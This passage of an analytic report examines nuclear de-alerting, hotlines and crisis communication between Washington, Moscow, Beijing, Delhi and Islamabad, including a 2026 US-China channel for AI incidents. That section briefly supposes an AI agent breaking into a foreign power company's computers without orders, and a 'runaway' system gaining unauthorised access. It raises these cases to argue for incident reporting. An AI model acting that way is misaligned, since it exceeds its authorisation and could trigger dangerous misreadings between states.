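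Another method is to jam the silo lid or bury it under soil or rock, which would take a bulldozer some hours to clear. Satellites could see the mound, but Karas warns that it might be fake, or light enough for the lid to push aside. Bailey and Barish think explosives could clear it quickly. Crews would also have to remove and replace the obstruction whenever the missile needed maintenance.

Storing warheads apart from their missiles causes the longest delay. Karas estimates that reloading one missile would take hours to days, and reloading tens or hundreds would take weeks to months. In the 1990s Blair thought the US Air Force would need years to reload all its silo missiles, because it had too few vehicles and trained crews. It had about 2,000 warheads on those missiles then and has about 400 now, so the job would be smaller. Inspectors could check a random sample of missiles for warheads,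 as they did under earlier arms treaties, but New START has expired, so the United States and Russia would have to negotiate new inspection rights.

None of these methods suits submarines at sea very well. A submarine that had to fetch a missing part from port would lose the advantage of staying hidden. Blair and his Princeton colleagues Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel proposed keeping submarines at the reduced alert level they already used while travelling to their patrol areas. Russian mobile launchers would need a modification that delayed firing but still let them drive out of their garrisons.

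| Measure | Time to reverse | Can the other side verify it? | Forces it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety switch set to block launch | Hours for one missile, perhaps days for a whole force | By inspection, with doubts about hidden backups | Silo missiles |
| Battery or similar part removed | Hours to days | By inspection, helped by sensors on silo lids | Silo missiles |
| Silo lid obstructed | Hours for each silo | Partly by satellite, better by inspection | Silo missiles |
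| Warheads stored apart | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for hundreds | By sample inspections and lid sensors | Silo missiles and submarines in port |
| Reduced alert on patrol | Hours | No | Submarines at sea |
| Launcher disabled but able to drive | Hours | By frequent inspection | Mobile missiles |

### The stand-down of 1991

From 1959 to 1967, half of America's strategic bombers stood ready to take off within 15 minutes. On 27 September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush ordered all bombers still on alert to stand down, and crews put the bombers' weapons into storage. He gave the same order for 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States was due to destroy under START I, an arms treaty signed that summer. Crews removed the launch panels from the control centres, set the safety switches, and later took out the warheads and missiles.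 Demolition teams destroyed the last of the silos at the end of 1997.

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded on 5 October by announcing that Soviet heavy bombers would also come off alert, along with 503 land-based missiles. The EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009), a report on a seminar of American and Russian experts, adds that he had the warheads of air-defence missiles moved into warehouses. Neither leader waited for a new treaty or inspections.

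Advocates often cite this exchange as a precedent, but Christopher Ford, a former US envoy on nuclear nonproliferation, considers it a weak one in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010). He points out that the two governments no longer wanted most of the weapons involved. Both sides also kept many other missiles ready to fire, so 1991 offers little guidance on what would happen if neither side had any missiles ready.

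The bombers are a better precedent, because both countries intended to keep them. A bomber whose weapons are in storage is an easy target. But Karas notes that nobody seriously doubted that the United States could retaliate, because it still had submarines at sea. The bombers show that a state can safely de-alert weapons it means to keep if enough of its other weapons would survive an attack.

The United States and Russia still had their bombers off alert in 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the United States kept nearly all its silo missiles and several submarines ready to fire. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in its 2025 yearbook that about 2,100 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian.

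Other nuclear states have generally kept their weapons less ready. Britain's submarine on patrol needs several days' notice to fire. Analysts think Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles. India has traditionally done the same, though some of its newer missiles travel in sealed canisters that could hold a warhead in peacetime. China also used to store its warheads separately, but the Stockholm institute thinks China may now keep some on missiles, which fits its move towards launch on warning.

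In 2015 a Global Zero commission, chaired by Cartwright and including Dvorkin, proposed a much larger stand-down, in which the United States and Russia would take 20% of their launch-ready forces off alert within a year and the rest over the following ten years. Cartwright suggested that getting a missile ready again could take 24 to 72 hours. The commission also wanted a binding agreement requiring every nuclear state to keep its weapons off high alert.

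In the early stages of de-alerting, each side could check the other's behaviour while keeping most of its own missiles ready. The final stage would be much harder, because neither side would have missiles ready to fire if the other cheated.

### When does a slower missile give a leader more time?

A longer launch time helps a leader only if the weapons, or enough others, would survive an attack in the meantime. Suppose the United States set the safety switches on all its silo missiles and Russia then attacked without warning. By the earlier estimate, the president would have about 690 warheads left, nearly all on submarines. Because the submarines would survive, he could take hours to decide how to use those warheads. The switches would only prevent him from launching the silo missiles in haste.

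If crews had also moved the submarines' warheads into storage on land, launching would take days longer, but a Russian strike on the storage sites could leave the president with almost nothing to launch. He would have less time to decide than he has today, because he would have to protect or reload the warheads before the strike.

Storage could also let Russia destroy the American warheads with far fewer of its own. In the earlier estimate, Russia used 800 warheads to destroy 360 of the 400 American warheads in silos. If the Air Force stored all 400 at its three missile bases, and two warheads were enough to destroy each site, Russia would need only six. It might still fire at the silos in case the United States had hidden spare warheads. Karas thinks Russia might protect its own warheads better, because it could have very deep shelters.

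Brown and Lewis contrast "lengthening the fuse" with "putting time on the clock". They want the president to order the military to plan on holding back nuclear forces for days or longer before retaliating, rather than slow the weapons themselves. Some forces would stay on alert, since a hidden submarine that is ready to fire lets the president wait for the facts and still use it.

Ford counts decision time over a longer period, which includes the time leaders have before any warning of an attack, the minutes between warning and impact, and the time after the warheads land. De-alerting adds time after a warning but may reduce it earlier in the crisis. In *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* (2010), a short summary of his case, Ford concludes that the two sides in the debate are talking about different time horizons.

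During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced the blockade in a speech on the evening of 22 October 1962. If his missiles had needed 72 hours to become ready and he had wanted them ready for the speech, crews would have had to start on the evening of 19 October. He did not settle on a blockade until the afternoon of 20 October, so he would have had to decide whether to re-alert the missiles before he had chosen a policy. Moscow might also have inferred from visible preparations that he had found the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

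Ford would rather keep the ability to launch on warning and make leaders less likely to want to use it. He recommends better protection for command systems, so that a president could ride out an attack, and missile defences that could stop a few accidental launches. But Russia might fear that those defences would also stop its retaliation if a first strike had weakened its forces.

### The re-alerting race as a game

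Critics of de-alerting warn of a re-alerting race, in which both sides hurry to make their weapons ready and one may strike before the other has finished. They compare this danger to the mobilisations of 1914. Simple game theory can show when a government that does not want war would still join such a race.

Suppose the United States and Russia have both de-alerted their forces and are in a serious crisis. Each must choose whether to wait or re-alert without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the harm to the United States in arbitrary units, and the harm to Russia is the same with the roles reversed.

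| | Russia waits | Russia re-alerts |
|---|---|---|
| United States waits | 0 | 24 |
| United States re-alerts | 2 | 6 |

If both sides wait, they have time to talk, and the harm is 0. If one side re-alerts while the other waits, its harm is 2, because it has raised tension needlessly. If both re-alert, they are in a dangerous crisis with weapons ready to fire, and the harm is 6. A side does worst if it waits while the other re-alerts, since it might then lose much of its force in a first strike.

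Let p be the probability that Russia re-alerts. If the United States waits, its expected harm is 24p. If it re-alerts, its expected harm is 2(1 − p) + 6p, or 2 + 4p. The two are equal when 20p = 2, so re-alerting is better when p is above 10%.

In general, the threshold is c/(c + d), where c is the harm of re-alerting needlessly and d is the additional harm of being caught waiting instead of joining the race. Here it is 2/(2 + 18), or 10%. When being caught would be far worse than overreacting, even a slight suspicion justifies re-alerting.

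Both sides waiting is stable as long as each believes the other will probably wait. But both re-alerting is also stable, and with a threshold of 10%, a crisis could easily push them into it. Each government would also know that the other had reason to act on a small suspicion, which would make it more suspicious.

We can make d depend on how long the slower side is exposed. That side is exposed for the time it takes to notice the other's re-alerting, plus its own re-alerting time, minus the other's. Suppose both sides need 24 hours to re-alert and Russia could hide its work until it finished. The United States would then be exposed for 24 + 24 − 24 = 24 hours. If each hour of exposure adds 0.75 units of harm, d is 18, as in the first table.

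| Circumstances | Hours exposed | Extra harm from waiting (d) | Probability above which re-alerting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden re-alerting, 24 hours for each side | 24 | 18 | 10% |
| The same, but survivable submarines cut the harm per hour by nine-tenths | 24 | 1.8 | 53% |
| The United States notices after 2 hours, 24 hours for each side | 2 | 1.5 | 57% |
| The United States notices after 2 hours but needs 48 hours, against Russia's 24 | 26 | 19.5 | 9% |
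| Survivable submarines, notice after 2 hours, 24 hours for each side | 2 | 0.15 | 93% |

Submarines raise the threshold from 10% to 53% even if Russia re-alerts in secret, because a first strike would destroy less of what the United States needs. Blair went further and argued that Russian re-alerting would offer no significant advantage if the United States kept enough survivable weapons. In the game, that would make d zero. If staying out of the race were safer than joining it, d would be negative, and the United States should wait even if it were sure Russia was re-alerting.

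Equal re-alerting times matter because the slower side has to start early. If American crews needed twice as long as Russian ones, noticing the Russian work after two hours would help very little, and the threshold would fall to 9%. Equal times are hard to arrange when one country relies mainly on submarines and the other on land-based missiles. Ford cites a Russian view that ensuring them would be "an almost insoluble task."

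Visible steps shorten the time a government is exposed. They also discourage it from moving first, because the other side would see the move and probably follow. The harm from a needless re-alert would then rise from 2 to 6, and with equal times the threshold would rise from 57% to 80%. But a mistaken report would also spread quickly. If Russia misread maintenance at American silos as re-alerting and the United States noticed the Russian response within two hours, both forces could be ready to fire about a day later. Ford objects to close monitoring for this reason, although he thinks hidden measures could be worse, because neither side would trust them and both would be tempted to cheat.

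These numbers are invented, and changing them would move the thresholds. The ordering of the outcomes matters more, and it assumes that both governments want to avoid a war. If one government expected to gain from being the only side ready, c would be a benefit, and that government would re-alert regardless of what it expected the other to do. The best protection against such a government would be survivable forces, which leave it little to gain from a first strike.

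### Why official reviews rejected the idea

George W. Bush and Barack Obama both promised as candidates to take missiles off "hair-trigger" alert, but neither did. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration considered taking silo missiles off alert and keeping fewer submarines at sea. It concluded that such steps could give an adversary a reason to attack before re-alerting was complete.

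A bipartisan commission led by the former defense secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger had rejected de-alerting a year earlier and recommended giving the American and Russian presidents more time and information instead. Chambers and colleagues endorsed both conclusions in 2019. They would have reconsidered if the risk of accidental war had grown or international security had improved, but they saw neither change. They also worried that a race to put missiles back on alert would turn an ordinary crisis into a nuclear one sooner.

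Advocates of de-alerting reply to the 2010 review that an attack on de-alerted silos would still leave the submarines. That argument works for putting safety switches on silo missiles, but not for keeping more submarines in port, where one attack could destroy several. Blair and his colleagues weakened their own case by proposing to halve the number of submarines normally on patrol. It would be safer to leave the submarines at sea and lengthen their launch preparations.

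Advocates of de-alerting share the Perry-Schlesinger commission's aim of giving leaders more time, but doubt that better information alone will stop a launch on a false warning. As a compromise, participants in the EastWest Institute's seminar suggested making de-alerting part of a wider shift towards retaliating after an attack, with dialogue and survivable forces to reduce the risk of a race.

Chambers and colleagues add that crews would lose skill if they no longer had to be ready every day, and might then make mistakes when re-alerting missiles. An incident in 2007 supports them. An American bomber flew across the country with nuclear cruise missiles that its crew did not know were armed, and the EastWest Institute's report notes that people have blamed lower alert levels and less frequent training. Advocates of de-alerting can reply that Britain's submarine crews patrol continuously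 even though their missiles need days of notice to fire. Regular exercises would also preserve skills, but they cost money, and Bailey and Barish expect governments to cut such spending in peacetime. A rival might mistake an exercise for the start of a race to re-alert.

Bailey and Barish think most de-alerting measures are impossible to verify with confidence, so an enemy could secretly keep some weapons ready. Karas is less dismissive of inspections, but he finds no measure that convincingly meets all his tests, which include visibility, cost, survivability and equal re-alerting times. Blair also wants adequate verification, but his main answer to the risk of cheating is that a few hidden missiles could not disarm a country whose other forces would survive. Karas accepts that anyone who thinks a few hundred survivable warheads are enough for deterrence can apply his tests less strictly.

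Both laboratory studies cite the danger of theft, since a warhead in storage or on a truck is easier to steal than one on top of a missile. Blair replied that internationally monitored storage would be safer than the existing arrangements. A government could also avoid the problem by using safety switches, which leave the warheads on the missiles.

Bailey and Barish also objected in 1998 that de-alerting would bypass the arms treaties then under negotiation. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel expected de-alerting to speed up the reductions those treaties required. This dispute matters much less now that New START has expired, because there is no treaty process left to bypass. But the expiry makes verification harder.

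Some critics doubt that American de-alerting would address the main danger. In 1998 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned against disrupting a stable force to address a risk that de-alerting American weapons would not remove. The main worry at the time was a false alarm in Russia, whose warning system was decaying. Blair replied that Russia kept its missiles ready largely because it feared a first strike from American submarines, and that it might be willing to slow its own missiles if those submarines needed a day to prepare.

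Blair's answer depends on Russia believing that the submarines had been slowed down. Karas doubts that Russia would take its land-based missiles off alert based on American declarations it could not check. American submarines could instead patrol beyond the range of their Russian targets. Russia could then ask one to surface within a few hours so that observers could confirm its position, while the rest stayed hidden. That would be more convincing but would require close cooperation between the two navies.

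Russia also seems to have little interest in de-alerting. At the EastWest Institute's seminar, Russian experts argued that removing warheads would end nuclear forces' deterrent role. Russia depends more on land-based missiles than the United States does, so it would lose more by slowing their launch. Gorbachev's quick response in 1991 shows that a Russian government can reciprocate, but he was giving up weapons his country could no longer afford.

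### The extra hours and their cost

For silo missiles backed by submarines, the objection that de-alerting would start a race to re-alert is weaker than the official reviews suggest. Russia could gain little by striking first, so the US president would have little reason to hurry. The objection is much stronger if crews move warheads to a few storage sites, or if a country keeps most of its weapons where a surprise attack could destroy them, as Russia does in peacetime.

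De-alerting could delay an unauthorised launch as well as a mistaken one. But Karas notes that if nuclear weapons took longer to prepare, a conventional attack might seem safer, and an aggressor might try to seize territory before the other side was ready.

De-alerting would probably add no decision time in the regional war that Chambers and colleagues consider most likely. Tension would rise for days, and both sides might well re-alert their missiles before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Leaders would have to make the decision to re-alert early in the crisis, when they knew least about what the other side intended.

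| | Time gained | Situation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety switches on silo missiles | Hours instead of about ten minutes, if submarines and command survive | A reported missile attack, even if the president is wrongly certain of it | Up to 360 US warheads lost in a real attack; some pressure to re-alert early in a crisis |
| Silo warheads stored apart | The same for the president's decision, with weeks or months to restore the force | The same | All 400 silo warheads exposed to a few attacking ones; a greater risk of theft and of a race |
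| Submarines at sea on reduced alert | Some hours before they could fire | A false warning | Slower retaliation; command must survive longer; little reassurance for Russia unless it can check |
| The 2015 plan, once complete | 24 to 72 hours before either side could fire | A false warning in either country | A race in a serious crisis unless forces are survivable and re-alerting times are equal; Russia gives up more |

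## Do hotlines buy time?

A hotline is a direct link that two governments keep open for emergencies. It can help a leader find out whether an alarming event was an accident, an exercise or an attack, though it does not delay a missile's arrival. In a crisis that lasts hours or days, it can also make waiting safer, because each side can ask what the other is doing before assuming the worst.

In the few minutes before a missile lands, a hotline would help mainly if the other side called first. A president with seven minutes to decide would hardly have time to send Moscow a question and wait for officials there to translate it, find someone who knew the answer, and reply. But Russian officers who had fired a missile by mistake could warn Washington at once. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might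 involve a nuclear detonation.

### The link between Washington and Moscow

In October 1962, while Kennedy's advisers debated what to do about Cuba, a long letter from Khrushchev proposing a way to end the crisis took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. By the end of the crisis, Moscow was broadcasting its replies on the radio to save time.

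The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. A cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The link carried typed text rather than speech because its planners worried that in a live conversation a leader might speak rashly or an interpreter might make a mistake. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. Using text gave leaders an exact record of each message and let them consult advisers before replying.

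The two countries added satellite circuits in 1978, a fax service for maps and pictures in 1986, and a computer link with email in 2008. These upgrades made the link faster and harder to cut, but leaders still sent their messages in writing.

Washington and Moscow first made serious use of their hotline on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages over the next six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate. He told Kosygin that this was their only purpose, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Without it, Soviet or Egyptian officers might have thought the United States was joining the war.

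On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin threatened military action. Johnson replied in less than an hour, but he also moved American warships closer to Syria. Israel accepted a ceasefire that day. The exchange let Johnson explain that he was pressing Israel to stop, though the ships and the pressure on Israel may have mattered more than the messages.

In the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October to complain that Israel had broken a ceasefire. His most alarming message came the next night, when he suggested that Soviet troops might intervene alone. Dobrynin read this message to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, over an ordinary telephone. The United States then put its forces worldwide on higher alert. American officials did not use the hotline to explain the alert, because they wanted Soviet intelligence to notice it and take it as a warning.

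### Military lines and risk-reduction centres

Hotlines between leaders are for political decisions, while military lines connect officers who control forces. American and Russian commanders, for example, used one to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. Officers can often settle an incident before their leaders need to act, but they may not know what their governments are planning. These lines are also easy to suspend, as Russia did with the Syrian line in April 2017 to protest an American missile strike.

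Nuclear risk-reduction centres do more routine work. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create them in 1987 and opened them in 1988. Staff work day and night to exchange notices required by treaties, including at least 24 hours' warning of long-range missile tests. Officers are less likely to raise an alarm over a launch they expect, so the centres can spare leaders some decisions made in a hurry. The notice has to reach the people watching the sensors, and Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995 probably did not.

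On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had notified the United States 30 minutes earlier through the risk-reduction channel, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving a brief warning. American officers could therefore match the launch to Russia's notice, but they still had to trust Russia about the missile's payload.

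### When nobody answers

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing there. A hotline between the two presidents had existed since 1998, but American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official who would take their calls. China held the crew for 11 days.

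The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on their own hotline in 2007. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

Chinese officials may not have answered because officers lacked the authority to speak until the party leadership had agreed on a position, which can take longer than the incident itself. Another possible reason is that some Chinese officials argue that hotlines encourage American forces to operate close to China. If they are right, a hotline could make incidents more frequent even while making each one easier to manage.

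China also suspends communication as a protest. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have had only limited contact through it. Regular talks on safety at sea also stopped after the visit and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

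In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to continue the work. The Chinese defence ministry called this the working group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). A memorandum could specify who answers a call and how quickly, but it could not stop either government from suspending the line.

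India had a working military hotline to Pakistan on 9 March 2022, when it accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile that landed about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. The missile flew for less than seven minutes, so a call might not have reached anyone in time. But India acknowledged the accident only two days later, after Pakistan had described the missile's path at a press conference. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. Pakistani commanders had to decide for themselves whether India was testing their defences, and the hotline played no part in their restraint.

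### The India-Pakistan hotline in May 2025

The Indian and Pakistani armies' directors general of military operations have had a direct line since 1971. In May 2025 the line failed to limit the fighting at first but later helped to end it.

India bombed what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan early on 7 May. The Indian director, Rajiv Ghai, later said that he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, Kashif Abdullah, but that Pakistan had turned him down and warned of a severe response. Over the next three days, the two countries attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery, and by the morning of 10 May they were striking each other's air bases.

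According to India's foreign ministry, Pakistan's diplomatic mission in New Delhi then asked, at 12:37 Indian time, for a call between the two directors, but Pakistani officers had technical trouble connecting to the hotline. The ministry says the two men spoke at 15:35 and agreed to stop all firing at 17:00.

The call took almost three hours to arrange, and the agreed ceasefire came less than an hour and a half after it. Each side accused the other of violations that evening, but the ceasefire then held. The directors spoke again on 12 May and agreed to continue it.

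The hotline let two officers with authority over the forces agree on an exact time to stop fighting. It is less clear that it made either government want a ceasefire. American officials had been calling leaders in both capitals, and President Donald Trump announced the truce before either country did. Pakistan credited American mediation, while India said the two militaries had settled the matter directly. Under either account, leaders could have already decided to stop and used the hotline to carry out that decision.

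The three-hour delay would be far longer than a missile's flight time in a nuclear crisis. A regional war unfolds over hours or days, which would leave time for technicians to repair the line, provided that both sides could hold back until then.

### Shared warning data

Governments could also exchange sensor data, so that one side's data might expose an error in the other's. American and Russian officers tried this at a temporary centre in Colorado at the turn of the millennium, when both governments feared that computers might misread the year 2000. They watched American warning data together and saw no false alarm, although the sensors detected short-range missiles that Russia was firing at Chechnya.

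Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to set up a permanent exchange of missile-warning information, and Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement in June 2000 for a joint centre in Moscow. The centre never opened. The governments first argued over taxes and legal liability for the construction work, and then relations worsened. Karas thought cooperation on missile warning might reduce the risks of keeping weapons on alert.

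Shared data would help most with a launch by a third country or a misread event such as the Norwegian rocket, and less if Russia's sensors reported an American attack. American officers in the centre could show their Russian colleagues a screen with no launches on it, but the United States would show them the same screen if it really were attacking. Russia would have more reason to believe the data if its own engineers could check that the data came straight from the satellites, but this would reveal how well the American satellites worked.

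### Links among several states

Connecting every pair of the nine nuclear-armed states by hotline would require 36 separate links. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, is developing CATALINK, a shared alternative for sending short, secure messages between several governments. Its designers want simple devices that every participant can inspect, and a network that can reroute messages if war or a cyberattack disables ordinary communications.

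A multi-state link would be useful when a missile's target or origin was in doubt. A government could send one explanation to everyone at once instead of calling each capital in turn. But a leader might be less frank in front of several rivals, and each additional terminal would give intruders another way in. No group of nuclear states has adopted CATALINK, so it hasn't been used in a crisis.

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for China, Russia and the United States (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). The three presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks and that earlier dialogues broke down over politics. Washington ended its talks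 with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Beijing did not follow up a 2023 meeting with Washington because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

An AI system could create a new kind of false alarm. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company's computers without orders, American officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick message from Beijing could give them a reason to investigate before retaliating.

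The White House announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that negotiators had discussed, before the summit, using the channel to explain an autonomous system's action that the other side might mistake for an attack.

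The US-China AI alert channel does not appear to be operating yet. On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

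Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included this. By the end of November, neither government had announced that the incident channel had opened.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can be set up, each government would need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, officials in Beijing or Washington might learn of a runaway system from its victims. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it to each other. Triolo suggested including an AI agent that gains unauthorised access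 to computers in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly. Such an incident would be the hardest kind to report, because a government would have to tell its rival that its own command system, or the rival's, might be compromised. A low threshold for alerts would give officials practice but might bury the important messages, while a high one could leave the channel unused until the first real emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such an emergency.

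### Can a leader believe the message?

A government that has attacked has good reason to deny it. In December 1979, Carter protested over the hotline against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops to protect the country from outside threats. Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government, and Carter said publicly that Brezhnev's answer was false.

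Military lines can carry false assurances too. In February 2018 American officers in Syria saw a hostile force gathering near Khasham, where US troops were stationed. They called their Russian counterparts, who said the force was not theirs. When it attacked, American aircraft and artillery killed many of its fighters, including Russian mercenaries. The Russian officers may have lied or may not have known who was there.

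Bayes' rule shows how much a denial should change a leader's mind. Let p be the probability that an attack is real before the denial arrives, a the probability that an attacker would send a denial, and b the probability that an innocent government would. After the denial, the probability of an attack is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). The table's figures are illustrative, including the leader's starting estimate of p = 20%.

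| Kind of message | Attacker would send it (a) | Innocent government would send it (b) | Chance of attack after the message | Chance of attack if no message comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple denial | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Denial with evidence that is hard to fake | 10% | 95% | 3% | 82% |
| The same, but innocent governments often fail to answer | 10% | 50% | 5% | 31% |

A simple denial over a hotline changes nothing, because an attacker would be just as willing to send one. Evidence that an attacker could rarely provide is much more useful. After an accidental launch, for example, Russia might disclose the missile's exact path and let Americans see that its other forces were standing down.

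When innocent governments nearly always answer, silence is alarming. In the second row, silence raises the estimated chance of an attack from 20% to 82%. A cut cable or a sleeping official could then make a crisis worse. Regular tests and a backup route would help a leader tell a broken link from a refusal to answer. South Korean officials make routine daily calls to North Korea, so they noticed at once when the North stopped answering in April 2023.

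### Forged messages

A leader also needs to know who sent a message. On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. According to Pakistani press reports, aides put the call through without the usual checks, and Pakistan's air force went on high alert. AI has since made such impersonation easier. In 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in voice and text messages to three foreign ministers.

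The 1963 link had some protection against forgery. Each side supplied the other with tapes of random characters, which the machines combined with the text of each message. Each stretch of tape was used only once. Without a matching tape, an outsider could neither read a message nor compose a new one that would make sense at the other end. But someone who controlled the cable and guessed a message's exact wording could have altered it, because changing a character of the coded text changes the corresponding character of the decoded message.

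Modern systems can detect forged or altered messages by adding an authentication tag, a short code that a computer calculates from the whole message and a secret key. If even one letter is changed, the tag no longer matches. With a well-designed 64-bit tag, a forger without the key would have about one chance in 18 billion billion of guessing it. A voice call through an authenticated terminal gets similar protection, but a familiar voice on an ordinary telephone is weak evidence of who is speaking.

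An authentication tag confirms only that a message came from a machine with the right key. The sender could still be lying, or someone could have taken over the terminal. For an important message, staff could call back through a second link and ask a named official to confirm it, which would take a few more minutes.

### Do hotlines change outcomes?

It is hard to tell whether hotlines have prevented wars. Leaders are more likely to use one when they already want to avoid fighting, so a good outcome may follow its use without being caused by it. Johnson and Kosygin, who used the hotline during the 1967 war, both wanted to stay out of the fighting. On the most dangerous night of the 1973 war, the superpowers communicated through an ambassador and by telephone instead of the hotline.

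The best evidence that hotlines help is for narrow tasks. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* explained a specific movement of aircraft, and the Indian and Pakistani officers agreed on a specific hour to stop firing. In both cases the other side could soon check the message by watching where the aircraft went or whether the guns stopped. There is much less reason to think a hotline can reassure a leader about another government's intentions.

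A hotline also helps an attacker stall. If intelligence showed that North Korean launchers were about to leave their bases, Pyongyang could ask for six hours to investigate and use that time to disperse the launchers. It could also seize territory and then call to propose a ceasefire. A hotline might lead Russian leaders to think they could talk a president out of retaliating, though the effect is probably small, because they could make the same appeal through an embassy or a public broadcast.

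A leader can limit these drawbacks by setting a deadline for an answer and continuing to protect his forces while he waits. Sending bombers into the air or submarines to sea preserves his options, and he can use the hotline to explain the movements.

A hotline call could give a leader facts that an AI advisor lacks. In the six-hour consultation described earlier, staff would have time to ask the other government about a key claim and check the answer against new satellite images, but in six minutes they would probably not get an answer.

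| | Time gained | Situation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' text link | Almost none in the last minutes unless the other side calls first; perhaps hours in a slower crisis | An accident or a regional war that both leaders want to contain | False assurances; an attacker can play for time; silence may look hostile |
| Military hotline | Hours or days if it helps to stop the fighting | Incidents and conventional fighting, as in May 2025 | Either side can suspend it; officers may not know their government's plans |
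| Risk-reduction centre | Prevents some short windows from arising | Missile tests and other launches announced in advance | A false notice could disguise an attack |
| Shared warning data | Perhaps a few minutes | A third country's launch or a misread rocket | Reveals what sensors can detect; one side could falsify its data |
| Multi-state link | Unknown, because no group of nuclear states has adopted it | A crisis involving three or more nuclear states | More places for an intruder to get in; less frank messages |
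| US-China AI-incident channel | None until it operates; then possibly hours | An AI system's action that looks like a deliberate attack | Governments may reveal weaknesses; an attacker could blame a runaway AI |

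## Would a duty to consult slow a leader without weakening deterrence?

A duty to consult would make leaders question their own officials before ordering a nuclear strike, and some versions would also require the officials' consent. The delay might expose a mistake, and if consent were required, a refusal could stop a rash order. But requiring consent could also block a justified strike if the people who had to agree were dead, out of reach or undecided.

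That danger is smallest for first use, meaning a nuclear strike on an enemy that has not used nuclear weapons. A government considering first use often has hours or days, while one under missile attack may have minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that most scenarios leave time for several people to take part in a launch decision.

### What American law requires now

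An American president does not have to consult anyone, though the conference call held during a missile attack gives him a chance to hear from advisers. In a slower crisis, Chambers and colleagues expect the National Security Council to weigh the options, although a president might prefer to talk to a few people he trusts.

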